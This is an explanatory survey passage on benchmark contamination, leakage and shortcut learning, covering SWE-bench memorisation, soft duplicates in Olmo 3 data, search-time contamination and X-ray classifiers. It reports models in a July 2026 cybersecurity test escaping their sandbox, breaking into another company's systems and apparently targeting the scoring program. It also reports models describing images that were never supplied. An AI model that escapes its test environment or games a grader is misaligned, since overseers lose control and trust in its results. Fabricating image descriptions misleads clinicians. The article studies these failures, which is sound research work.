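- A chat version of GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one task's description and reproduced the fix. This included a check for a missing password, which the fragment did not mention.
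- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, named the file and function that a repair had changed. It recalled the four lines of code involved and quoted the programmer's comment above them word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It gave details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

Claude may have learned its four lines from the project's own public code, which contained them before the repair. Which copy a model read doesn't matter for the score, but it matters a great deal to anyone trying to clean the training data, because removing the benchmark would leave the projects' code in place. OpenAI gave examples but no count, so the audit establishes that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points each gained.

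GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If memory explains all 31 successes, contamination added about six points out of 100 to the model's score, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

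The audit also found faulty tests. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never gave, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These faults are unrelated to training data, and they lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because o3 struggled with them, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The two problems interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

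OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken.

### Soft contamination in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues could look for reworded items because they chose Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They searched a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all of the post-training data. Every MBPP problem they looked up had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces result is more striking, because many tutorials cover simple MBPP tasks such as flattening a list. The 76% figure is probably too low for the full corpus, since they did not search the other 99% of the pre-training text.

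The makers of Olmo 3 had filtered their data for test items. To see what such filters achieve, the researchers applied several published ones to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All of them together removed 10.9%, and for MBPP only 0.6%. (Exact copies had slipped through too. The reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since corrected this.)

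#### Gains on items the model had not seen

To test whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves. The duplicates were either exact copies or new versions of the same problems. For the new versions of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries generated from trees of facts, they wrote new stories from the same trees. They paraphrased the ZebraLogic puzzles and wrote alternative programs for MBPP.

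Each benchmark also has a control, a different test meant to measure a related ability. A model that has become better at reasoning or programming should also score higher on the control. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact copies: unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
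| New versions: seen half | 85.8 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| New versions: unseen half | 86.2 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Control before fine-tuning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Control after new versions | 29.3 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points whether or not the model had trained on a version of the particular mystery. Training on new versions of MBPP problems raised scores on the unseen half by 7 points, but training on exact copies barely helped there. On ZebraLogic, only training on exact copies raised scores. The "unseen" half of ZebraLogic was also compromised, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the benchmark.

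The researchers call the MuSR pattern shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that reaches the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that such gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak. The control for MuSR is a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scores 28%, when random guessing gives about 24%. A model can get much better at solving mysteries and still fail a test that hard. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The best-matched control is HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs as MBPP does, and the score on it rose by nearly 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

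They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training texts that were closest to the test items without duplicating them. This did not meaningfully improve scores, and it lowered them on ZebraLogic. They conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to raise scores. For MuSR, this comparison is weaker than it looks because the closest texts were not very close and included nothing like a MuSR mystery. The model that gained 20 points, by contrast, was trained on murder mysteries in MuSR's style.

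#### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in real training, so the researchers also tested a more realistic mix. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four new versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The resulting models scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

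I would treat those figures as a demonstration that modest contamination can matter, not as an estimate of how much it inflates real scores.

The rate comes from easy programming exercises, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data.

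### Remembering items or learning a benchmark's habits

Classifier A's score inflation disappeared on new patients from the same hospitals, but Olmo 3's inflation on MuSR persisted on new mysteries from the same benchmark. A new test from the same source would therefore not detect Olmo 3's inflation, just as it did not detect Classifier B's reliance on the corner mark.

Reworded test items reached the training data, which is leakage. The model seems to have learned something from them that is common to the whole benchmark, such as the way MuSR's stories hide a motive, or how long a chain of reasoning its mysteries need. A model can apply such habits to mysteries it has never seen. They might be shortcuts that work only on MuSR, or part of a real skill at weighing evidence, and only a good control test could distinguish the two. The rise on HumanEval suggests that at least some of the gain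 on MBPP was real skill. Researchers disagree about whether practising a benchmark's type of task counts as contamination.

### How much does contamination inflate scores?

Developers' estimates of the effect of contamination vary widely. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that it had very little effect overall, while Meta estimated in its Llama 3 report that it may have raised scores by up to 14 points on one benchmark. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compare these figures in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* and make the best case for not worrying too much about contamination.

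Researchers trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text between 4 and 144 times. They held out 10,000 other questions for comparison. The effect on accuracy depended on the amount of training text. The Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. In a model with 774 million parameters trained by that rule, four copies of each question raised accuracy from 49% to 65%. But many current models train on ten or more times the recommended amount. When the researchers inserted the questions early in a smaller model's training and then trained it on five times the recommended amount of clean text, even 144 copies no longer made a measurable difference.

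The same happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after only 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update. If γ is the size of the updates (the learning rate) and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ. The share of an early update that survives *T* steps is therefore about

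(1 − γλ)^*T* ≈ e^(−γλ*T*).

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, about 5% of an early update is left after 100,000 steps. This decay doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything, because an early update can still influence later ones. In the experiments, though, forgetting was faster than the formula predicts. By this estimate, Llama 3's largest model has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data.

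*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found strong forgetting, although the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant. Forgetting stalled when Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same text instead of new text. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies bunched near the end, and copies in web data are likely to be spread evenly.

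#### What post-training brings back

The most direct reply comes from Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pre-training of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets included in the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones, as Bordt and colleagues would predict. But after both kinds of model were post-trained on clean data, the contaminated ones again scored higher, by more than two points in nearly every case and by four at most. They had therefore retained an effect of the test data that their scores before post-training did not show.

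After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the contaminated tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret as a sign of more general learning. GSMPlus is doubtful evidence for this because its makers edited GSM8K questions to create it. By the definition above, many of the leaked items could be partial copies or soft duplicates of GSMPlus questions. HumanEval is better evidence because its problems have a separate origin.

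*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examined tests in which the model writes out a solution. With one copy of the MATH benchmark in the training data, models reached a lower loss on it (a measure of how poorly they predict the text) than the fitted trend allows for any amount of clean training. This result concerns how well models predict the text of the solutions, and it relies on extending the trend to infinity. Like Bordt and colleagues, the paper also found that adding fresh training data weakens the effect of contamination.

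Given these results, a few stray copies early in a long pre-training run are a minor concern. But a difference of two to four points is enough to reorder models that score close together. The forgetting experiments also provide little evidence about soft contamination, because they used exact copies followed by a lot of clean text. In Olmo 3, duplicates also appeared in the post-training data, with much less training left to reduce their effect.

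### Answers found during the test

A model can now find test answers without having trained on them, because many current systems are agents that search the web and run programs while they work on a question. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six medical benchmarks. It distinguished between search results that only pointed to a benchmark, pages that contained the question or its source, and pages that gave both the question and the answer.

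Only pages with the answer helped consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent studied most closely found pages with the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it opened such a page and 79% just after. The researchers estimated that overall scores were inflated by only up to 4%, because the agent would have answered many of the questions correctly anyway. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

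Looking things up is a legitimate part of a research agent's job, but it becomes leakage when the agent uses a page that exists only because the question is on a test. Such a page would not exist for a question that comes up in real use. For example, no web page gives the diagnosis of a doctor's next patient.

Filtering the training data cannot prevent this, and neither can new questions once they are online. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must check for it in every run. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", the research group Epoch AI cuts off network access during the test and deletes any project history from after the bug report, because that history contains the human fix. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sealed environment and broke into another company's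 systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, OpenAI first said that the break-in reached an answer key, while independent investigators concluded that the models were targeting the scoring program.

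## Spurious correlations and why models learn them

Every leak described so far involved information that should not have reached the training data or the model's inputs. A spurious correlation can arise even when engineers divide their data correctly and keep the test set out of training. It occurs when a feature in the data correlates with the right answer for the wrong reason, though researchers disagree about which reasons are wrong.

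### "Spurious" in statistics and in machine learning

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it does not come from one quantity causing the other. It may be an accident of the sample, or a third quantity may cause both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give examples involving the moon. In one sample, air quality seems to follow the moon's phases, but the pattern disappears in a new sample. The size of the tides and the brightness of the night are also correlated, because both depend on the moon. This correlation is spurious too, since changing the tide would not change the light. But it holds month after month, so a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

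Machine learning relies on such correlations all the time. To find out whether one thing causes another, a researcher would ideally change the first and watch the second, but a training set is usually a fixed record that doesn't allow such experiments. Engineers often don't need to know the cause anyway, as in the tide example. In machine learning, calling a correlation "spurious" has therefore come to mean, roughly, that a model shouldn't use the feature. This definition doesn't specify who decides which features a model shouldn't use, or on what grounds.

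### Two definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that gives the right answers on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but not on data from a different one. The rule that the engineers intended gives the right answers on all three.

They demonstrate this with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can tell them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules work well on new pictures with the same layout, so an ordinary test set can't show which one the network has learned. Their network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing when they moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended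 rule. The network's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give a more formal definition that doesn't mention failure. A task maps a set of input features, *F*(input), to a target *y*. Some of the inputs form a smaller set, *F*(relevant), which contains the features that people want the model to use. A feature *f* has a spurious correlation with the target if

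*f* is in *F*(input), *f* is not in *F*(relevant), and *f* is correlated with *y*.

A shortcut arises when a trained model bases its decisions on a spuriously correlated feature. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, even a perfect one.

Steinmann and colleagues divide spurious correlations by origin, using the task of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds:

- World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so a model can often get the answer from the background.
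- Sampling-induced correlations come from the way people collected the data. If one photographer signed all the pictures of waterbirds and none of the landbirds, the signature gives away the answer in that dataset and nowhere else.

A larger or more careful sample can remove the signature's correlation with the label, but not the water's, because even a perfectly representative set of photographs would show most waterbirds near water. Whether the water's correlation is a problem depends on the task. For someone classifying birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is the spurious one.

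A model that uses the wrong feature but rarely fails can meet one of the two definitions and not the other. Zech and colleagues describe a possible case involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays with that label show a tube, which is easier to detect than the collapse itself. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, a model that detects them might score well at one hospital after another. By the formal definition, it has learned a shortcut. By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the shortcut would be revealed only if someone tested the model on patients who had not yet been treated, such as new arrivals in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

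### Four grounds for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang analysed 287 papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts to find out what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". Only 12 of the papers (4%) relied on causation. Most of the rest relied on one or more of four other grounds.

| Ground | What researchers expect of a correlation | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | It holds in data the model has not seen | 126 (44%) |
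| Relevance | It has to do with the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Using it does no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | A person doing the task would use it | 53 (18%) |

The categories overlap, and the counts depend on the coders' judgement, because many papers never define the term exactly.

A correlation can be objectionable on one ground but not on another. For example, online abusers often target minorities, so posts that mention gay people are abusive more often than other posts. This correlation is real and stable, and a model that uses it to detect abuse may stay accurate on next year's posts, so it is unobjectionable on the ground of generalizability. But the model will also flag harmless posts in which people mention that they are gay, which makes the correlation highly objectionable on the ground of harm. Such systems have rated neutral words like "gay" and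 "lesbian" as highly toxic.

Each ground also has its own difficulties. Someone could always construct a dataset in which a given correlation fails, so saying that a feature "does not generalise" means little without a target population, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely name one. Whether a feature is relevant depends on which labels the dataset allows. One ImageNet picture shows an angler holding a fish. Its label is "tench", the name of the fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has no label for anglers.

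Human-likeness is an awkward standard in medicine, where developers often hope their models will do better than people. Alex DeGrave, who worked on the study of COVID-19 X-rays, gives an example in an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). A model might judge from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and conclude that COVID-19 is more likely. DeGrave calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", since older patients did have the disease more often. But a doctor expects the model's finding to come from signs of disease in the image, and may already have taken the patient's age into account.

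Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That is true of the choice of task, population and acceptable harm, but once people have made those choices, much of the rest is a matter of fact, such as whether a corner mark predicts pneumonia among next year's patients.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Most training algorithms look for the model *f* with the lowest average error on the *n* training examples:

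*L*(*f*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) over all examples *i*.

Here *x*ᵢ is the input, *y*ᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. The formula does not measure how the model reaches its answers. A radiologist's label records that a patient is ill, but not which shadow on the lung shows it. If the corner mark reduces the average error, training can lead the model to use the mark just as it can lead the model to use the shadow.

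The invented X-rays from the two hospitals show how far this can go. In that example, reading the lungs gives the right answer for 70% of patients, and reading the mark gives it for 90%. Suppose that the two make their mistakes independently, and that an ideal algorithm makes the best possible use of both. It gives each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

- lungs: ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85
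- mark: ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

If the mark and the lungs both point to illness, the weights add up to 3.05, which means a 95% chance that the patient is ill. If the mark points to illness but the lungs look healthy, the total is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which still means a 79% chance of illness. The model's answer always follows the mark, and the lungs change only its confidence, so this ideal model gives the same answers as Classifier B and fails the shifted test in the same way.

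No amount of extra data from the same hospitals would change this, because the mark would still be right more often than the lungs. Better images might change it. If the lungs indicated the right answer 95% of the time, their weight would be 2.94, and the model would follow them whenever they disagreed with the mark. Several weaker signs can also outweigh the mark. Three independent signs in the lungs, each right 70% of the time, have a combined weight of 2.54 when they all agree. A model can therefore rely partly on a shortcut and partly on the intended features, as the pneumonia network seems to have done.

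The calculation agrees with a general finding that Steinmann and colleagues cite from earlier research, that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one. It doesn't explain what happens when both are equally reliable, as with the stars and moons. There the average error is the same whichever feature the model uses, and other parts of the training process decide. Geirhos and colleagues point to two:

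- Networks learn by many small adjustments, and this procedure tends to find simple rules before complicated ones.
- The usual penalty for classifiers, called cross-entropy, shrinks as the model's answers become confidently right. Once a simple rule works, little error remains to push the network towards anything else.

Simplicity is only part of the explanation. Steinmann and colleagues also cite cases in which networks adopted a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the intended feature.

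Very large networks can also fail to learn the intended feature because they can memorise the exceptions to a spurious one. In the invented example, the mark indicates the wrong label for one patient in ten. A small model that relied on the mark would keep making those errors on its training set, and using the lungs could help it correct some of them. A large model can use the mark for most patients and memorise the rest, so its training error falls to zero without using the lungs.

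### X-rays from different hospitals

Zech's study of pneumonia is the best-known case of a medical shortcut, although some researchers classify it as leakage. Its network had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) combined, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The network's AUC was also lower on each institution separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, which helps to explain the difference.

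Recognising the hospital helps a model rank patients when they come from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, but not when they all come from one. The network therefore did about as well in Indiana as it did within either of its own hospitals, and the score of 0.931 was high because it included comparisons between patients from different hospitals.

The experiment with artificial pneumonia rates shows the same thing under controlled conditions. When the two institutions had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on their own patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When the researchers put nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients against 0.1% at the NIH), the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two institutions' patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network seems to have learned the shortcut in place of some of what it would otherwise have learned about lungs, though the size of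 the fall is uncertain because Indiana had few cases.

Later accounts often state that the pneumonia network had learned to look for a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pictures behind this story came from a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify which hospital an image came from. That network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the hospital.

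Using a single hospital would not have removed the problem either. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand.

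#### COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. The teams had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so they took positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly, a problem researchers call worst-case confounding.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them taken from scientific articles, and their negative images came from a set of 112,120 NIH X-rays. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from these sources but 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain, about half as far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images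 had a similar drop, from 0.995 on new images from Valencia to 0.70 on images from the first two sources. The Spanish images all came from one region, but the negatives were from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

A fall in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, and the researchers tested some of them. X-rays in scientific articles may show unusually clear signs of disease, so "positive" could mean something different in the two datasets. They therefore retrained the network, labelling Spanish patients positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 on their X-rays. The gap remained, at 0.973 against 0.74. Simpler models didn't close it either.

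They also altered images directly, which is stronger evidence. X-rays carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and the marker's style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. For the healthy patient, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects in nearly all of 1,000 trials. However, this was a single pair of images. Swapping the markers made no significant difference in another pair, where a map of influential pixels had not highlighted them. The network evidently used the markers in some images and other features elsewhere, such as the position of the patient's shoulders.

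Some shortcuts can still work when a model is tested at another hospital. A network that learned to recognise a patient's sex in one of the datasets could also do so in the other. If men had COVID-19 more often than women in both places, recognising sex could improve the model's predictions in both. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This conclusion goes somewhat further than their measurements, which showed that such shortcuts were available but not how much each one contributed.

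These models probably did little direct harm, because DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used them. But the wasted effort was considerable. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason. How people assemble the data seems to matter a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

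### Answering half a question

Shortcuts in text are easier to test for, because researchers can delete part of a question and see whether a model still answers correctly. The classic example is natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. No one should be able to do this from the hypothesis alone.

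In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It correctly labeled about 67% of the examples in a well-known dataset called SNLI and 53% in its successor, MultiNLI, while guessing would get about a third right. Paid workers had written the hypotheses to go with given premises, and many of them wrote contradictions by adding a negative word such as "nobody". The classifier could learn these habits without seeing the premise. A model that receives only part of the input, when that part should not be enough for the task, is now known as a partial-input baseline.

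A partial-input baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that a model with the full input uses it. To test that, researchers need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set, HANS, in *Right for the wrong reasons*. They suspected that models were answering "it follows" whenever the two sentences shared most of their words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence does not follow from the first. BERT, then one of the best language models, did well on MultiNLI after training on it. On the HANS examples where the hypothesis did not follow, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it kept applying the rule about shared words.

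Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar result for a test of understanding arguments. BERT scored above chance by detecting words such as "not", and its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed those cues from the data.

### Multiple-choice tests of current models

BERT is long out of date, but many current benchmarks still let a model answer from only part of a question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items kept out of its training.

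| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (an expansion of a hard science test) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

Attempts to repair benchmarks have sometimes made them easier to answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong answers. This cut the success rate of random guessing from 25% to 10%, but the options-only model's score rose from 39% to 41%, presumably because the machine-written answers had a recognisable style. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, selected to be harder to answer from the options. After training, the options-only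 model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

These figures measure how much information the options contain. As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, a model that also sees the question does not necessarily use that information. They had also trained their model on hundreds or thousands of items from each benchmark. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A large commercial model might get similar training if its data include many items in the same style, in which case soft contamination would be one way of learning a shortcut.

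*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave stronger models, such as GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The models scored better than guessing, but reasoning for longer did not significantly improve their scores. When they were also given the question, their written reasoning still often used the same strategies. In a related experiment, training a model to reason raised its accuracy more on full questions than on the options alone, which suggests that most of the benefit of reasoning comes from working on the question.

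A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may also be using real knowledge. Someone who sees the options "Paris, Lyon, Marseille, Nice" can guess that the question asks for the capital of France. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, prompts the model to guess the missing question as well as the answer. A second model then checks whether knowing the answer to the guessed question would help with the real one. If so, the first model has inferred something sensible from the options. If it reproduces the question exactly, it may have seen the test before, which would be contamination.

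Researchers can also keep the question and remove the answer options. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical exam questions with and without options. Without them, accuracy fell by 31.3 points on average and by 24 to 40 points for individual models. Shortcuts are only one possible cause, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it. A doctor who would recognise the right drug in a list may be unable to name it unaided. The comparison between models is more informative. The larger model from each company beat the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without, so multiple choice understated the gap between weaker and stronger models.

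### Medical questions without the image

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini on six benchmarks of questions about images, three general and three medical. They then removed the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without the images.

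That percentage includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on questions with four options. It has kept 75% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 35 points to 20, which is 57% of the original advantage. Some of those 20 points may be legitimate, because many medical questions describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a good doctor could often make a reasonable diagnosis from those.

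The models described the missing image, sometimes in great detail, and gave the description as the reason for their answer. They rarely pointed out that the image was missing. On a separate set of questions with no images, the models in the study described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time on average. Their written reasoning looked the same whether or not there was an image, so a doctor could not tell from it which answers came from the picture. GPT-5.1 also scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark makers often use that instruction to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

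The high scores could come from patterns the models learned in how people write such questions, or from test items that were in their training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised their scores significantly, and Asadi and colleagues suspect both causes. To reduce the role of leakage, they took a text-only model with 3 billion parameters that was released a year before ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on the benchmark's public training questions, without any images, and tested it on the held-out ones. It outscored every frontier model they compared it with, and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

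The small model had no access to the X-rays, so it must have inferred many of the correct answers from the wording of the questions. The frontier models may not rely on the same patterns, because the small model was trained on thousands of similar questions and they may not have been. Even so, a top score on ReXVQA is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

Other tests indicate that current models do use images when a task requires it. *MedRealMM* (2026) scored models on real online consultations in China in which patients had sent doctors pictures. Adding the pictures raised frontier models' scores by 14 to 20 points, nearly doubling some of them. Specialized medical models gained little, partly because most could process only text. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), models judged whether medical images were correctly aligned, and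 the newest frontier models did well in most scenarios. On versions of the task that used contours, though, the best accuracy without task-specific training was 75%.

If adding images improves a model's performance, that doesn't show which features of the images produced the improvement. Zech's network also needed its X-rays, but part of the information it used from them was which hospital they came from.

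## Where the line is disputed

Researchers agree on what happened in Zech's pneumonia study but disagree about what to call it. The network had never seen the test patients. It ranked them well partly by recognising their hospital, and it did worse on patients from Indiana. Some researchers call this leakage, some call it a shortcut, and others would blame the test set alone. The choice of term matters in practice because a team looking for leakage usually starts by checking whether the training and test data overlap, and in Zech's study they didn't.

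### One result under three names

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage most broadly, as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises "as an artifact of the data collection, sampling, or pre-processing strategy". This relationship inflates the score because it is absent from the population that the scientific claim is about. They acknowledge that earlier writers did not treat an unrepresentative test set as leakage. They include it because, like the other types, it is caused by a spurious correlation and makes the score too high, and they give Zech's hospitals as an example.

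This breadth makes sense for the research they worry about, in which scientists use a model's score as evidence for a claim about the world, such as that civil wars are predictable. An engineer who suspects a fault can test the model with a small release, but a political scientist has no product to release and must find the faults beforehand. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore provide a form with 21 questions, on which researchers justify the split, the features, and the match between the test set and the claim. A failure on any of these leaves the claim unsupported, so researchers filling in the form have little reason to care which failures count as "leakage".

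However, when a model fails in a population that nobody made a claim about, they call this a "related but distinct limitation" rather than leakage. Oddly, this makes leakage depend on what a paper claims. A researcher who claimed only that the pneumonia network works at Mount Sinai and the NIH would have no leak. If the same researcher changed the paper's title to claim pneumonia detection in general, the paper would have one, even though the data, network and score were unchanged.

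Apicella and colleagues object that definitions like this confuse leaked information with biased evaluation. An unrepresentative test set makes the score misleading, but no information has passed from the test data into training. They ask at which stage of building a model the forbidden information gets in, and an unrepresentative test set doesn't let any in at any stage.

They extend the objection to teams that try many models on one test set and keep the best. They see this as the familiar problem of multiple comparisons, in which the luckiest of many attempts looks better than it is, and say that no knowledge leaks. That goes too far. The documentation for DataEval, a software package for checking datasets, compares the practice to tuning a robot batter against a pitcher it never sees. The designers learn only the score of each at-bat, yet after enough rounds they can work out that the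 pitcher throws just two kinds of pitch. A team that picks the best of 1,024 models by their test scores similarly gains up to ten bits of information about the test set (since 2¹⁰ = 1,024). That is very little information, but the team's choice of model depends on it.

Researchers who study shortcuts focus on the model rather than its test score. Steinmann and colleagues would call the link between a hospital's style of X-ray and pneumonia a sampling-induced correlation, and they trace all such correlations to selection bias, which Kapoor and Narayanan list as a form of leakage. But Steinmann and colleagues want to find and repair faulty models, and a network that relies on the hospital is faulty even if nobody tests it, whereas overlap between training and test data does harm only when a model is tested.

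DataEval's documentation connects the two vocabularies by describing sampling bias as the root of shortcut learning. In its example, photographs of parents with their children come mostly from one chain of shops, and a model learns to recognise the shop. This explanation fits that case and Zech's, but not the waterbirds, whose link with water doesn't come from sampling.

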